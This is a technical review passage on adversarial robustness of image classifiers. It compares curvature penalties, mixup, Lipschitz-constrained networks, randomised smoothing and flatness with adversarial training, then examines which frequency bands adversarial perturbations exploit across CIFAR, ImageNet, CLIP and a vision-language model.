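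To apply the bound, the researchers replaced the ReLU with a softer function whose sharpest bend can be reduced by training. They also limited how much each convolution and batch-normalisation layer can stretch its input. Batch normalisation rescales values to a common spread. Softening the ReLU alone or limiting batch normalisation alone cut the curvature by about three quarters, but limiting the convolutions alone did not reduce it.

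The next table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The "gradient penalty" directly penalises the length of the loss gradient. The PGD attack's perturbations had an $\ell_2$ norm of at most 0.1. APGD-t is a version of AutoAttack's self-adjusting PGD that targets specific wrong classes.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian size | Normalised curvature | Clean | PGD | APGD-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
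| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 22.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 23.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 50.3% |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 52.5% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 50.1% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 55.2% |

The low-curvature network and the CURE network have Hessians of similar size, but their accuracies under PGD differ by more than 20 points. Their gradients also differ, and the low-curvature network's is about two and a half times as long. CURE and the plain gradient penalty produce gradients of the same length and almost the same robustness. Most of CURE's benefit therefore probably comes from making the loss less steep, at least in this setting.

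Curvature does matter once the gradient is small. Adding the low-curvature design to the gradient penalty raised accuracy under PGD by 0.8, 2.3, 3.8 and 4.6 points at perturbation lengths of 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2. This fits the theory of Srinivas and colleagues, in which a perturbation of length $r$ changes the loss by at most about

$$r\,\|\nabla\ell\|\left(1+\tfrac12\,r\,\mathcal C\right),$$

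where $\mathcal C$ is the normalised curvature. The curvature term multiplies the gradient and grows with distance. The paper presents this as a proof that low curvature is necessary for robustness, but an upper limit can't prove that. High curvature allows a large change in the loss without forcing one.

The gains also held under Square Attack, the random search that is part of AutoAttack. The low-curvature network with the gradient penalty was 64.7% accurate, against 52.9% for the ordinary network and 66.9% for the adversarially trained one. The researchers describe their method as on par with adversarial training, but they compared it with a weak version that used only three PGD steps of total length at most 0.1, a fifth of the usual $\ell_2$ limit. The PGD tests used perturbations no longer than 0.2, at which the best network's accuracy fell to 45%.

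### Training for thicker boundaries

Yang and colleagues tried to widen the zone near the boundary where the network is unsure. They started from mixup, a training method that blends two images and their labels in the same proportion. A blend of 70% dog and 30% ship gets the label "70% dog, 30% ship". If a network fits such data perfectly, its probabilities change at a constant rate along the straight line between the two images.

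They prove that this constant rate is optimal in one sense. Suppose two images are a distance $D$ apart, and the probability of one class minus that of the other goes from 1 to −1 between them. Divide this range into $2c$ equal intervals. At a constant rate, each interval has a thickness of $D/2c$ along the path between the images. If the probabilities changed more slowly on one part of the path, they would have to change faster elsewhere, which would make another interval thinner. Mixup therefore maximises the thickness of the thinnest interval.

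Their own variant, noisy mixup, sometimes replaces one of the two images with random noise, labelled as a separate class, "none". On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained this way was 11.7% accurate under 20-step PGD at 8/255, compared with 2.0% for ordinary mixup. At 4/255 the figures were 25.7% and 6.3%. Accuracy on clean images fell from 96.0% to 94.4%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy at 8/255 rose only from 0.0% to 1.5%, and clean accuracy fell by six points.

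Noisy mixup did better against perturbations made for a different network, raising accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 46.3% to 78.0%. But such perturbations are much weaker than those made for the network itself, and Yang and colleagues did not test anything stronger than 20-step PGD. Ordinary mixup also thickened the boundary compared with ordinary training, yet the network had almost no robustness to perturbations of size 8/255. One likely reason is that mixup controls the probabilities along paths between whole images, which are far longer than a typical adversarial perturbation and run in different directions.

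### Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

The certificate described earlier, the score gap divided by the Lipschitz constant, gives a minimum boundary distance that no future attack can disprove. To use it, researchers need a network with a known constant. The Lipschitz constant of a chain of layers is no larger than the product of the layers' constants, so 20 layers with a constant of 2 each give a limit of about a million. The true constant can be much smaller. For example, suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has a constant of 10, so the product is 100, but the two layers together leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1. A certificate computed from the product would be a hundred times too small.

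Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this problem because they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length, so each matrix, and any product of them, has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. The activations between them can also have a constant of 1. An image whose top logit exceeds the next highest by 1.0 then has a certified $\ell_2$ radius of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$.

Rescaling the logits shrinks the score gap along with the constant, so a low constant is useful only if training also produces large gaps. *Lipschitz Thinking* notes that a better estimate of an ordinary network's constant does not move the boundary away from the images. The guarantee also covers only whether a label is stable, so a network that confidently labels a dog as a ship may have a large certificate for the wrong answer. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that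 the network labels correctly and with a certified radius no smaller than a chosen value.

Until recently, these networks were small, usually with at most 32 million weights, and fit even their training data poorly. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled them to between one and two billion weights. Earlier methods repeatedly converted ordinary matrices into orthogonal ones, which is slow. LipNeXt starts with orthogonal matrices and multiplies each by a small rotation at every training step. It approximates the rotation with a short series, which takes little computation, and corrects the accumulated error once per pass through the data.

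The constraint also limits how the network can combine neighbouring pixels. Hu and colleagues prove that a filter acting on a single channel, with the image wrapped around at its borders, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image or reverse its sign, but can't blur it or pick out edges. LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix the channels.

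### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn almost any existing classifier into one with a guarantee of robustness to small perturbations. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value, records the classifier's label, and repeats this many times. The new, smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so the original may still be easy to attack.

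Suppose the original classifier gives label A to a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image $x$. An attacker who adds a perturbation $\delta$ of length $r$ moves the centre of the noise, so A's share may fall. To find the worst case, compare how likely the noise is to land on a given point $x+\eta$ after the move and before it:

$$\frac{\text{density after the move}}{\text{density before it}} = \exp\left(\frac{\delta\cdot\eta - r^2/2}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

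This ratio depends only on how far the point lies in the direction of $\delta$. A's share therefore falls most if A occupies all the points furthest back in that direction, with a flat boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. For A to have share $p$, the boundary must be at a distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from $x$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The attacker's move reduces this distance by $r$, leaving A with a share of

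$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac r\sigma\right).$$

A keeps its majority as long as $r$ is below the certified radius

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, the certified radius is $0.25\times1.28 = 0.32$. With $p = 0.99$, it is 0.58. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a length of about 14, so the classifier has to recognise images under noise more than 20 times as long as either radius.

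$p$ has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then $p$ is at least 0.9931 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is still only 0.95. *Lipschitz Thinking* lists the amount of computation and the remaining chance of error as the main drawbacks. A Lipschitz-constrained network needs only one pass, and its guarantee is certain.

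The formula for A's reduced share means that $\Phi^{-1}(p)$, as a function of the image, has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/\sigma$. Dividing $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ by $1/\sigma$ gives $R$, so randomised smoothing, like the other method, divides a score by a Lipschitz constant.

Averaging over noise also removes high function frequencies. It multiplies a component with $k$ cycles per unit of distance by $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2k^2}$. At $\sigma = 0.25$, a component with one cycle keeps 29% of its amplitude, and one with five cycles practically disappears. The boundary $x_2 = 0.1\sin(100x_1)$ from the earlier example would become an almost perfectly straight line, because the noise spans several wavelengths.

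Smoothing doesn't move a boundary that is already flat. Noisy copies of an image on the boundary fall equally on both sides, so the vote is still tied. The linear classifier with scattered plus and minus weights, whose boundary lay about 1.3 brightness steps from a typical image, would be just as vulnerable after smoothing. Averaging removes thin regions and fine waves, but it can't correct a boundary that runs in the wrong direction. The original classifier also has to label noisy images correctly, which usually requires training it on them.

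Sometimes the thin regions reflect true differences between classes. If a class occupies a flat layer of width $w$ between two regions of another class, it wins the vote at the centre of the layer only if $w$ is more than about $1.35\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.25$, smoothing removes any layer thinner than 0.34, and the classifier mislabels the images inside it. More noise allows larger certified radii but also removes thicker layers.

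### Flatness protects only nearby points

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, give the main reason for caution about smoothness. By "flatness" they mean that the loss changes little when the network's weights change, not that the decision boundary is flat. They measure its opposite, relative sharpness, in the last layer of weights, $w$, which turns the features $\phi(x)$ computed by earlier layers into logits. For one image it equals

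$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\;\|\phi(x)\|^2\sum_j \hat y_j(1-\hat y_j),$$

where $\hat y_j$ is the predicted probability of class $j$. The sum is close to zero when the network is confident, whether or not it is right.

The link to adversarial perturbations is that the last layer multiplies the weights by the features. A change in the image changes the features, and some change in the weights would have had the same effect on the logits. If the loss is flat with respect to the weights, it should therefore also be flat with respect to small changes in the image. For a perturbation of length at most $\delta$, Walter and colleagues derive a bound of the form

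$$\text{increase in loss} \;\le\; a\,\kappa\,\delta^2 + b\,\delta^3 .$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers and on the length of the features, and $b$ also depends on the size of the last layer. Lower sharpness shrinks only the first term. Even with $\kappa = 0$, the loss can rise by $b\,\delta^3$, so the radius within which it is certain to stay below $\epsilon$ never exceeds $(\epsilon/b)^{1/3}$. In this sense, flatness implies local but not global robustness. The proof also assumes that the gradient with respect to the weights is zero for the given image. With softmax and finite weights, this is only approximately true, and only for images that the network labels correctly with high confidence.

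The experiments multiplied the last layer's weights by a factor $s$ after training, which changes the sharpness without moving the boundary. For example, with two classes, multiplying the weights by about 3.1 raises a probability of 0.9 to 0.999. The squared weights grow about tenfold while the sum in the formula falls about ninetyfold, so the sharpness drops by a factor of nine.

They attacked a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with very small PGD perturbations, up to an $\ell_2$ length of 0.025. At larger values of $s$, the loss stayed almost constant over a longer stretch around each image and then rose abruptly. In a separate test at 8/255, PGD accuracy rose from 0% at $s = 1$ to 93% at $s = 100$, matching the network's accuracy on clean images. But perturbations computed at $s = 1$ fooled the scaled networks every time, which shows that the flat loss had only masked the gradient.

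Walter and colleagues also tracked sharpness during an attack. It rose to a peak at the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, and then fell almost to zero as the network became confident in the wrong label. They call these flat regions of confident error the "Uncanny Valley". A simple threshold on sharpness separated adversarial images from ordinary ones with 92% accuracy, although an attacker who knew about the threshold might be able to evade it.

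An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had flat zones about 20 times as wide as the ordinary network's, but its average curvature was higher, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6. The researchers attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence. Comparing two networks by average curvature can therefore be misleading about which is more robust.

They also state that keeping the network robust over a wider area requires the loss to curve sharply at points away from the data. Their bounds only limit how fast the loss can rise, so they don't prove this. For example, if two images of different classes are 4 units apart and the loss has to stay flat for 1.8 units around each, the network has to switch from one confident label to the other within the remaining 0.4. This requirement comes from defining robustness as a limit on the increase in loss. If only the label has to stay the same, a boundary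 halfway between the images is 2 units from both, however gradually the probabilities change.

### Comparison with adversarial training in 2026

Adversarial training has improved much more than the smoothness penalties. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 models from the RobustBench leaderboard. Their robust accuracies range from 43.21% for a 2020 baseline to 70.69% for a 2023 model that the paper calls state of the art. The leaderboard rows in the table below come from Bunzel's larger collection, and all the figures are for CIFAR-10 with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255.

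| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy mixup, 2020 | 94.4% | 11.7% | PGD, 20 steps |
| CURE, 2019 | 83.1% | 41.1% | PGD, 100 steps |
| Average of 98 leaderboard models | 87.49% | 53.44% | AutoAttack |
| Best leaderboard model | 93.6% | 75.28% | AutoAttack |

The leaderboard models lead by a wide margin even though they faced the stronger attack. The gap overstates the difference between the training methods, since many of the leaderboard models are larger or had extra training data. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Srinivas and colleagues, which used the same network and data for each method, adversarial training was only about five points ahead of CURE under APGD-t. CURE combined with the gradient penalty beat adversarial training, 60.8% to 55.2%, but its clean accuracy was slightly lower and the adversarial training was weak.

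Certified accuracy can understate a network's robustness because a certificate can fall short of the true distance to the decision boundary, whereas accuracy under attack can overstate it because an attack can miss a perturbation that works. Most certificates use the $\ell_2$ norm. To cover every $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an $\ell_2$ certificate would need a radius of 1.74, which requires a logit gap of about 2.5 in a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1.

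LipNeXt has the highest certified accuracies among Lipschitz-constrained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At an $\ell_2$ radius of 1 on ImageNet, it certifies up to eight percentage points more images than earlier such networks, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest network size tested. In a 224 by 224 pixel photograph, a perturbation of that length, spread evenly, changes each value by about two thirds of a brightness step.

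## Are networks weakest against high-frequency perturbations?

Some networks are weakest against high-frequency perturbations, but many aren't. The frequencies at which the decision boundary is closest to an image depend mainly on the training images, and adversarial training can change these frequencies. The common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise comes largely from experiments on CIFAR-10, but classifiers trained on ImageNet often behave differently.

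### A flat boundary that only a checkerboard can cross

Suppose a linear classifier for CIFAR-sized images has weights of +1 and −1 in a checkerboard pattern, the same for all three colours. Its score responds only to the finest pattern that the pixel grid can hold. Adding a faint checkerboard of strength 8/255 to an image shifts the score by about 96, as much as the strongest attack shifted the scores of the earlier linear classifiers. Brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't shift it, and neither does adding stripes one pixel wide, because in both cases the contributions from the positive and negative weights cancel.

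Yet the boundary is flat and the function frequency is as low as possible. A strong response to high spatial frequencies is therefore not evidence that the output oscillates or that the boundary curves.

The example also shows how to measure boundary distance for one group of frequencies at a time. If an attacker of a linear classifier may use only the frequencies in a band $S$, the $\ell_2$ distance to the boundary is

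$$d_S(x) = \frac{|F(x)|}{\|P_S w\|_2},$$

where $P_S w$ is the part of the weights that lies in the band. For an image with a score of 16, the distance is 0.29 in any band that includes the checkerboard and infinite in every other band. If the weights were instead spread evenly over all frequencies, a band with 1% of the frequencies would have ten times the overall boundary distance, like the random subspaces that Fawzi and colleagues studied. A narrow band can therefore look safer than a wide one merely because it is narrow.

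### Single waves, gradients and spectra

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, each with its own direction and number of cycles. An image 32 pixels wide can hold up to 16 cycles across its width, and one 224 pixels wide can hold up to 112. The simplest Fourier test, which Yin and colleagues used in 2019, adds one wave at a time to an image, always with the same norm, and records how often the network makes a mistake. In *Understanding robustness and generalization of artificial neural networks through Fourier masks* (2022), Karantzas, Besier and colleagues summarise the result by saying that networks are more sensitive to high frequencies. They add that perturbations for ordinary networks tend to have higher frequencies than those for adversarially trained ones.

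*On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Tsuzuku and Sato, 2018) explains why a single wave can be so effective. A convolution applies the same small filter everywhere in the image. If the image wraps around at its borders, the filter can change a wave's strength but not its frequency. For example, a filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour removes uniform brightness but doubles the strength of vertical stripes one pixel wide, and two such layers quadruple it. In a stack of convolutions without activation functions, the most disruptive change of a given length is therefore a single wave.

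Which wave the network responds to most depends on the filter. If the filter averaged neighbouring pixels instead of subtracting them, the network would respond most to uniform brightness, which has zero frequency. Real networks are also not linear, so the result is only a rough guide to them.

In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari (2023) measures a network's sensitivity to all frequencies at once. A suitably scaled Fourier transform preserves lengths and angles, so transforming the gradient with respect to the pixels gives the gradient with respect to the waves that make up the image. The networks tested were consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, but these varied with the dataset, training method and architecture.

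Another approach is to run an ordinary attack and examine the spectrum of the perturbation, but this spectrum partly reflects how the attack works. Under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient. If the gradient is a smooth sine wave, its sign is a square wave, with about 19% of its energy at three or more times the original frequency. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), by contrast, searches the compressed representation inside an image-generating model, and its perturbations were concentrated near zero frequency. Perturbations from attacks that changed the pixels directly had more energy at high frequencies.

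### The case against high frequencies

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, made the best-known argument that high frequencies make networks vulnerable. They split CIFAR-10 images into a low-frequency part, containing frequencies up to a radius $r$ in Fourier space, and a high-frequency part containing the rest. For eight test images split at $r = 12$, a ResNet-18 correctly labelled the original and the high-frequency part, in which people can barely see anything. It mislabelled the low-frequency part, which looks almost the same as the original. If a network relies on details that people can't see, an attacker can change those details unnoticed.

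Eight selected images show that this happens, but they are not enough to tell how often. Wang and colleagues also derive a trade-off from such cases. If people give an image and its low-frequency part the same label but the network doesn't, the network can't be both accurate on the image and robust to perturbations as large as the difference between the two. This is true, but removing all the high frequencies may be a much larger change than an attack needs, so the trade-off doesn't explain why very small perturbations work.

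Their other experiments show how much networks depend on low frequencies. Networks trained only on the low-frequency parts of images labelled 61.7% of ordinary test images correctly with $r = 4$ and 75.2% with $r = 12$. Networks trained only on the high-frequency parts scored 20.0% and 10.0% respectively, where guessing would give 10%. The comparison favours low frequencies, because they make up most of an ordinary image and the networks trained on high frequencies had never seen them.

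The order in which networks learn frequencies also seems to depend on the data. After one pass through CIFAR-10 with the correct labels, a network could correctly classify about 40% of the training images from the lowest frequencies alone ($r = 4$). With randomly shuffled labels, it learned hardly anything from these frequencies, even by the end of training. Wang and colleagues conjecture that networks learn low spatial frequencies first because people labelled the images, and people rely on broad shapes. This explanation differs from the spectral bias that Rahaman and colleagues described, which concerns the frequency of the function a network learns and would apply to shuffled labels too.

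If high frequencies carry the attack, removing them with a low-pass filter should restore the correct label. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that accuracy on filtered adversarial images first rises to a peak and then falls as the filter lets more frequencies through. Accuracy probably starts low because the object is too blurred, and falls later because the perturbation takes effect. Middle and high frequencies caused the errors in convolutional networks, while low and middle frequencies caused them in transformers.

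Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that nobody can run this test in reverse, because removing the low frequencies to see whether they carry the attack also removes much of what identifies the object. They also argue that the early success of blurring and JPEG compression as defences encouraged the false conclusion that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency, since most of those experiments used CIFAR-10 and the defences worked less well on larger datasets.

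### Boundary distance by frequency band

A more direct test finds the shortest adversarial perturbation within each frequency band. Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) ran this test in *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, using a version of DeepFool restricted to the chosen frequencies. They defined the bands with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves, and gave every band the same number of waves so that band size would not distort the comparison.

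For an ImageNet ResNet-50 and a small MNIST network, the decision boundary was close at low frequencies and far away at high ones. High-frequency perturbations therefore needed much more energy to cross it, the opposite of what one would expect if the networks were weakest against them. For a CIFAR-10 network, the distances were fairly even across the spectrum.

To find out whether the data or the network caused this pattern, the researchers swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the swapped images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the distances to the boundary largely swapped too, so the boundary was now closer at high frequencies. The architecture was the same, so the pattern depended mainly on which frequencies held useful information in the data.

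A second experiment removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 of the 32 by 32 DCT frequencies. A network trained on these filtered images became almost insensitive to the missing frequencies, yet its accuracy on ordinary test images fell by only about three percentage points. A network already trained on the original images changed in the same way after a few more passes of training on the filtered ones. Without that retraining, a network trained on the originals was just 27.45% accurate on filtered images, because it had come to depend on high frequencies that it largely didn't need.

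Adversarial training increased the distance in every frequency band on all three datasets, with the largest increase at high frequencies. That larger increase is not evidence that the networks had been weakest there. On ImageNet, the high-frequency distance was already much greater than the size of the training perturbations before adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the training perturbations had hardly any high-frequency content.

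Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues used artificial data with two useful directions to illustrate how a small change in one direction can move the boundary in another. The classes differed by a small, adjustable amount along the first direction and alternated in layers 10 units apart along the second. When each class's offset from the middle in the first direction was below 0.2, the network separated the layers and nearly ignored the first direction. Above 0.5, it used a straight boundary across the first direction, even though a boundary between the layers could have stayed much farther from the data. They think adversarial training works similarly, with small low-frequency changes causing the network to abandon high-frequency features.

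### Attacks target the frequencies that the classifier uses

Learned frequency masks provide further evidence that the vulnerable frequencies are the useful ones. A mask $M$ multiplies each wave in an image by a factor, and an inverse Fourier transform turns the result into a filtered image $\bar x$. Karantzas and colleagues keep the network fixed and look for the mask that minimises

$$\sum_x e^{\left[L(\bar x)-L(x)\right]^2} + \lambda\,\|M\|_1 .$$

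The first term penalises any change in the classification loss, and the second drives the factors towards zero. Only the frequencies needed for classification should remain.

The researchers trained an 11-layer network on greyscale images from five ImageNet classes. Adversarial training moved the frequency mask towards low frequencies, though more in some directions than in others. When the researchers computed a separate mask for each image, it kept very few frequencies. The filtered images looked like unrecognisable textures, but the network classified them as well as before. Removing only the frequencies the mask had kept left the images recognisable to people but reduced the network's accuracy by about 45%. Applying an image's mask to its adversarial version undid the attack, although this requires the original image.

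Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, compute two masks for each image. One keeps the frequencies needed for the correct label, and the other keeps those that an adversarial version needs to remain misclassified. The researchers estimate how many variables it takes to describe both sets of masks together. If the sets are related, this number is smaller than the sum for the two sets separately. The resulting correlation was between 0.60 and 0.66 for three attacks on a CIFAR-10 network, and between 0.56 and 0.63 for a convolutional network and a transformer on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

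A simpler measure, cosine similarity, averaged about 0.49 on CIFAR-10. This is limited evidence, because the masks have no negative values and even unrelated ones would have some similarity. The first measure is more convincing, since randomly re-pairing the masks rarely produced such a strong correlation. Both measures indicate that attacks tend to use frequencies the classifier already relies on, but neither shows which band is weakest.

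### The vulnerable band varies with the dataset

Maiya and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 with ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a version of ImageNet with fewer classes and lower resolution. They ran PGD with the gradient restricted to one of 64 DCT frequencies, or to a wider band, and measured the networks' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, high-frequency attacks worked best against an ordinary ResNet-18, and low-frequency attacks worked best against an adversarially trained one. On the other two datasets, low- to middle-frequency attacks worked best against both kinds of network.

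The attacks took the sign of the gradient after restricting its frequencies, so some energy from the low-frequency attacks leaked into higher frequencies. This leakage would make low frequencies look more dangerous than they are, so it can't explain why high frequencies did more damage on CIFAR-10. The gradient spectra also differed between datasets in the same way with a VGG-16 network and with an $\ell_2$ limit.

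The effect of training with missing frequencies varied by dataset. When the researchers randomly dropped 90% of the frequencies in the lowest quarter of the spectrum, accuracy fell by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest quarter had little effect except on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 networks can evidently rely heavily on fine detail, while ImageNet networks depend more on coarse structure.

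*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) supports this with a newer architecture. Judging by the spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations, an ordinary ImageNet transformer relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, but still relied more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained transformer did.

### CLIP and vision-language models

CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions, classifies a picture by choosing the best match among short texts such as "a photo of a dog". Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, found that low-frequency attacks on CLIP needed an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255 to do as much damage as high-frequency attacks at 2/255. At 16/255, the perturbations were visible as wavy patterns.

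They also passed 1,000 ImageNet images through increasingly strong low-pass filters and measured how much CLIP's internal representation of each image changed. It changed gradually for clean images and images with random noise, but abruptly for adversarial images, even when the perturbation was limited to 1/255. The perturbations that attacks normally find in CLIP therefore depend heavily on middle and high frequencies.

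A third result is harder to interpret. In four CLIP image encoders, between 89% and 95% of the gradient's energy lay in the middle and high frequencies, but most frequencies belong to that band. If the dividing line was at a radius of 40, the default for the low-pass filter in the same study's defence, a gradient with its energy spread evenly across all frequencies would have 10.0% of it in the low band for a 224-pixel image and 4.5% for a 336-pixel one. The measured shares were almost the same, at 9.8% to 11.0% for the three encoders with 224-pixel inputs and 5.2% for the one with 336-pixel inputs.

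The width of the bands may also account for part of the eightfold difference between the attacks. A low band that ended at a radius of 30 would contain 5.6% of the frequencies. If the gradient were spread evenly over the spectrum, a perturbation in that band would have to be about four times as long as one in the remaining frequencies to have the same effect. The remaining factor of about two could reflect a real difference in sensitivity.

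Nie and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation: a penalty that pushes perturbations towards low frequencies counteracts the attack. However, their derivation assumes that the strongest perturbations are high-frequency. Such a penalty would oppose the high-frequency part of any perturbation, even in a network equally sensitive to all frequencies.

CLIP is also vulnerable at low frequencies if the attacker isn't bound by a small $\ell_\infty$ limit. An attack that adjusted the colours of the whole image cut its ImageNet accuracy from 63.9% to 2.2%. A defence based on low-pass filtering raised this only to 3.7%, because the altered colours passed through the filter. The same defence kept accuracy at 57.3% against a small adversarial patch in one corner.

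Low-frequency and high-frequency attacks succeeded almost equally often against Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 400 multiple-choice examples with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The success rate was 79.0% for low-frequency PGD, 82.3% for high-frequency PGD and 81.3% for PGD without a frequency restriction. Every perturbation available to the high-frequency attack was also available to the unrestricted one, so the unrestricted attack's lower success rate must reflect an imperfect search. The three-point gap between the bands is therefore weak evidence that the model is more vulnerable to one than the other.

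Both bands clearly contain effective perturbations at this limit, but so many attacks succeeded that the experiment can't show which band would fail first at 1/255 or 2/255. Wani and colleagues also report that random noise in either band changed about half of the model's answers. That is surprisingly high for faint noise, given that rotating the image changed only 12%, so the noise test may have measured something other than sensitivity to frequency.

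### Why the results differ

The table lists the tests that restricted attacks to a band.

| Study | Data or model | Training | Perturbation size | Most vulnerable frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | MNIST and ImageNet | Ordinary | Shortest in $\ell_2$ | Low |
| Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Shortest in $\ell_2$ | Fairly even |
| Maiya and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | $\ell_\infty$, up to 8/255 | High |
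| Maiya and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | Low |
| Maiya and colleagues | ImageNet and TinyImageNet | Both | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | Low to middle |
| Nie and colleagues | CLIP | Images with captions | $\ell_\infty$, 2/255 to 16/255 | Middle to high |
| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | Images and text | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | No clear difference |

The dataset is the best-supported explanation for which frequencies a network is weakest against, because swapping the frequencies in the images changed the boundary while the architecture stayed the same. The training method also matters, since adversarial training reversed the pattern on CIFAR-10. Results from ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, like those of Wang and colleagues, therefore don't carry over to ImageNet classifiers or adversarially trained networks.

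What counts as a "high" frequency depends on image resolution, which makes studies hard to compare. The finest pattern possible in a CIFAR-10 image, a checkerboard, has a radius of about 23 in Fourier space, so a low-frequency band with a radius of 30, as in one of the CLIP tests, would include every frequency in the image. But resolution alone doesn't explain the differences between datasets. When Maiya and colleagues shrank the ImageNet and TinyImageNet images and trained new networks, the gradients still differed from those on CIFAR-10.

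The choice of norm probably matters less. On a CIFAR-10 image, under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255, a uniform shift and a checkerboard can both reach an $\ell_2$ length of 1.74, and most other single waves can reach about 1.23. The limit therefore doesn't favour high frequencies over low ones. The size of the limit matters more, because differences between frequency bands disappear once attacks succeed in all of them.

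The results for CLIP and the ImageNet ResNet-50 are the hardest to reconcile because both studies used ImageNet photographs. They may differ because the ResNet-50 study compared frequency bands of equal size, while the CLIP study may have compared a small low-frequency band with a much larger band of higher frequencies. Suppose a network's gradient has four times as much energy at each low frequency as at each of the others, and 5.6% of frequencies count as low. About 81% of the gradient's energy would still lie in the middle and high frequencies. The network would therefore look most vulnerable at low frequencies if the bands were equal in size, but at higher frequencies if they were split this unevenly. However, CLIP also learned from captioned images instead of ImageNet labels, and may actually rely more on fine detail. Measuring CLIP's boundary distance in bands of equal size would help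 to separate the two explanations.

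## How do convolution, downsampling and attention affect frequency sensitivity and robustness?

Convolution, downsampling and attention all influence which frequencies a network responds to, but changing one of them adds little robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit of 8/255. The training images still matter most, but architecture makes a difference when the images contain useful information in several frequency bands, because networks trained on the same images can then rely on different bands.

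### Why convolutional networks favour few frequencies

A convolution applies a filter, called a kernel, across the image. Many settings of the kernel's weights usually fit the training data equally well, but gradient descent tends towards particular ones. This tendency is called implicit bias, and mathematicians can describe it exactly for simple linear networks.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, used an earlier theorem about networks with two linear layers and kernels as wide as the image. Without activation functions, the layers combine into a single set of weights $w$. Let $\hat w_k$ be the strength of these weights at frequency $k$. On almost any data that a flat boundary can separate, and under some technical conditions, gradient descent approaches the weights that minimise

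$$\|\hat w\|_1 = \sum_k |\hat w_k|$$

among all those that give every training example a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class.

The sum comes from the way layers combine. Convolving two kernels multiplies their strengths at each frequency, so a combined strength of $c$ requires strengths $a$ and $b$ with $ab = c$. Gradient descent favours small squared weights, and $a^2 + b^2$ is smallest when $a$ and $b$ are equal in size, which gives a penalty of $2|c|$ for that frequency. In a fully connected linear network the penalty is proportional to $c^2$, so spreading the weights over many frequencies reduces the total. Ten frequencies of strength 0.1 have a tenth of the penalty of one frequency of strength 1 if the strengths are squared, but the same penalty if they are added. With $L$ layers the penalty is proportional to $|c|^{2/L}$, so spreading increases the total when there are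 more than two layers, although the theorem then guarantees only that training reaches a stationary point.

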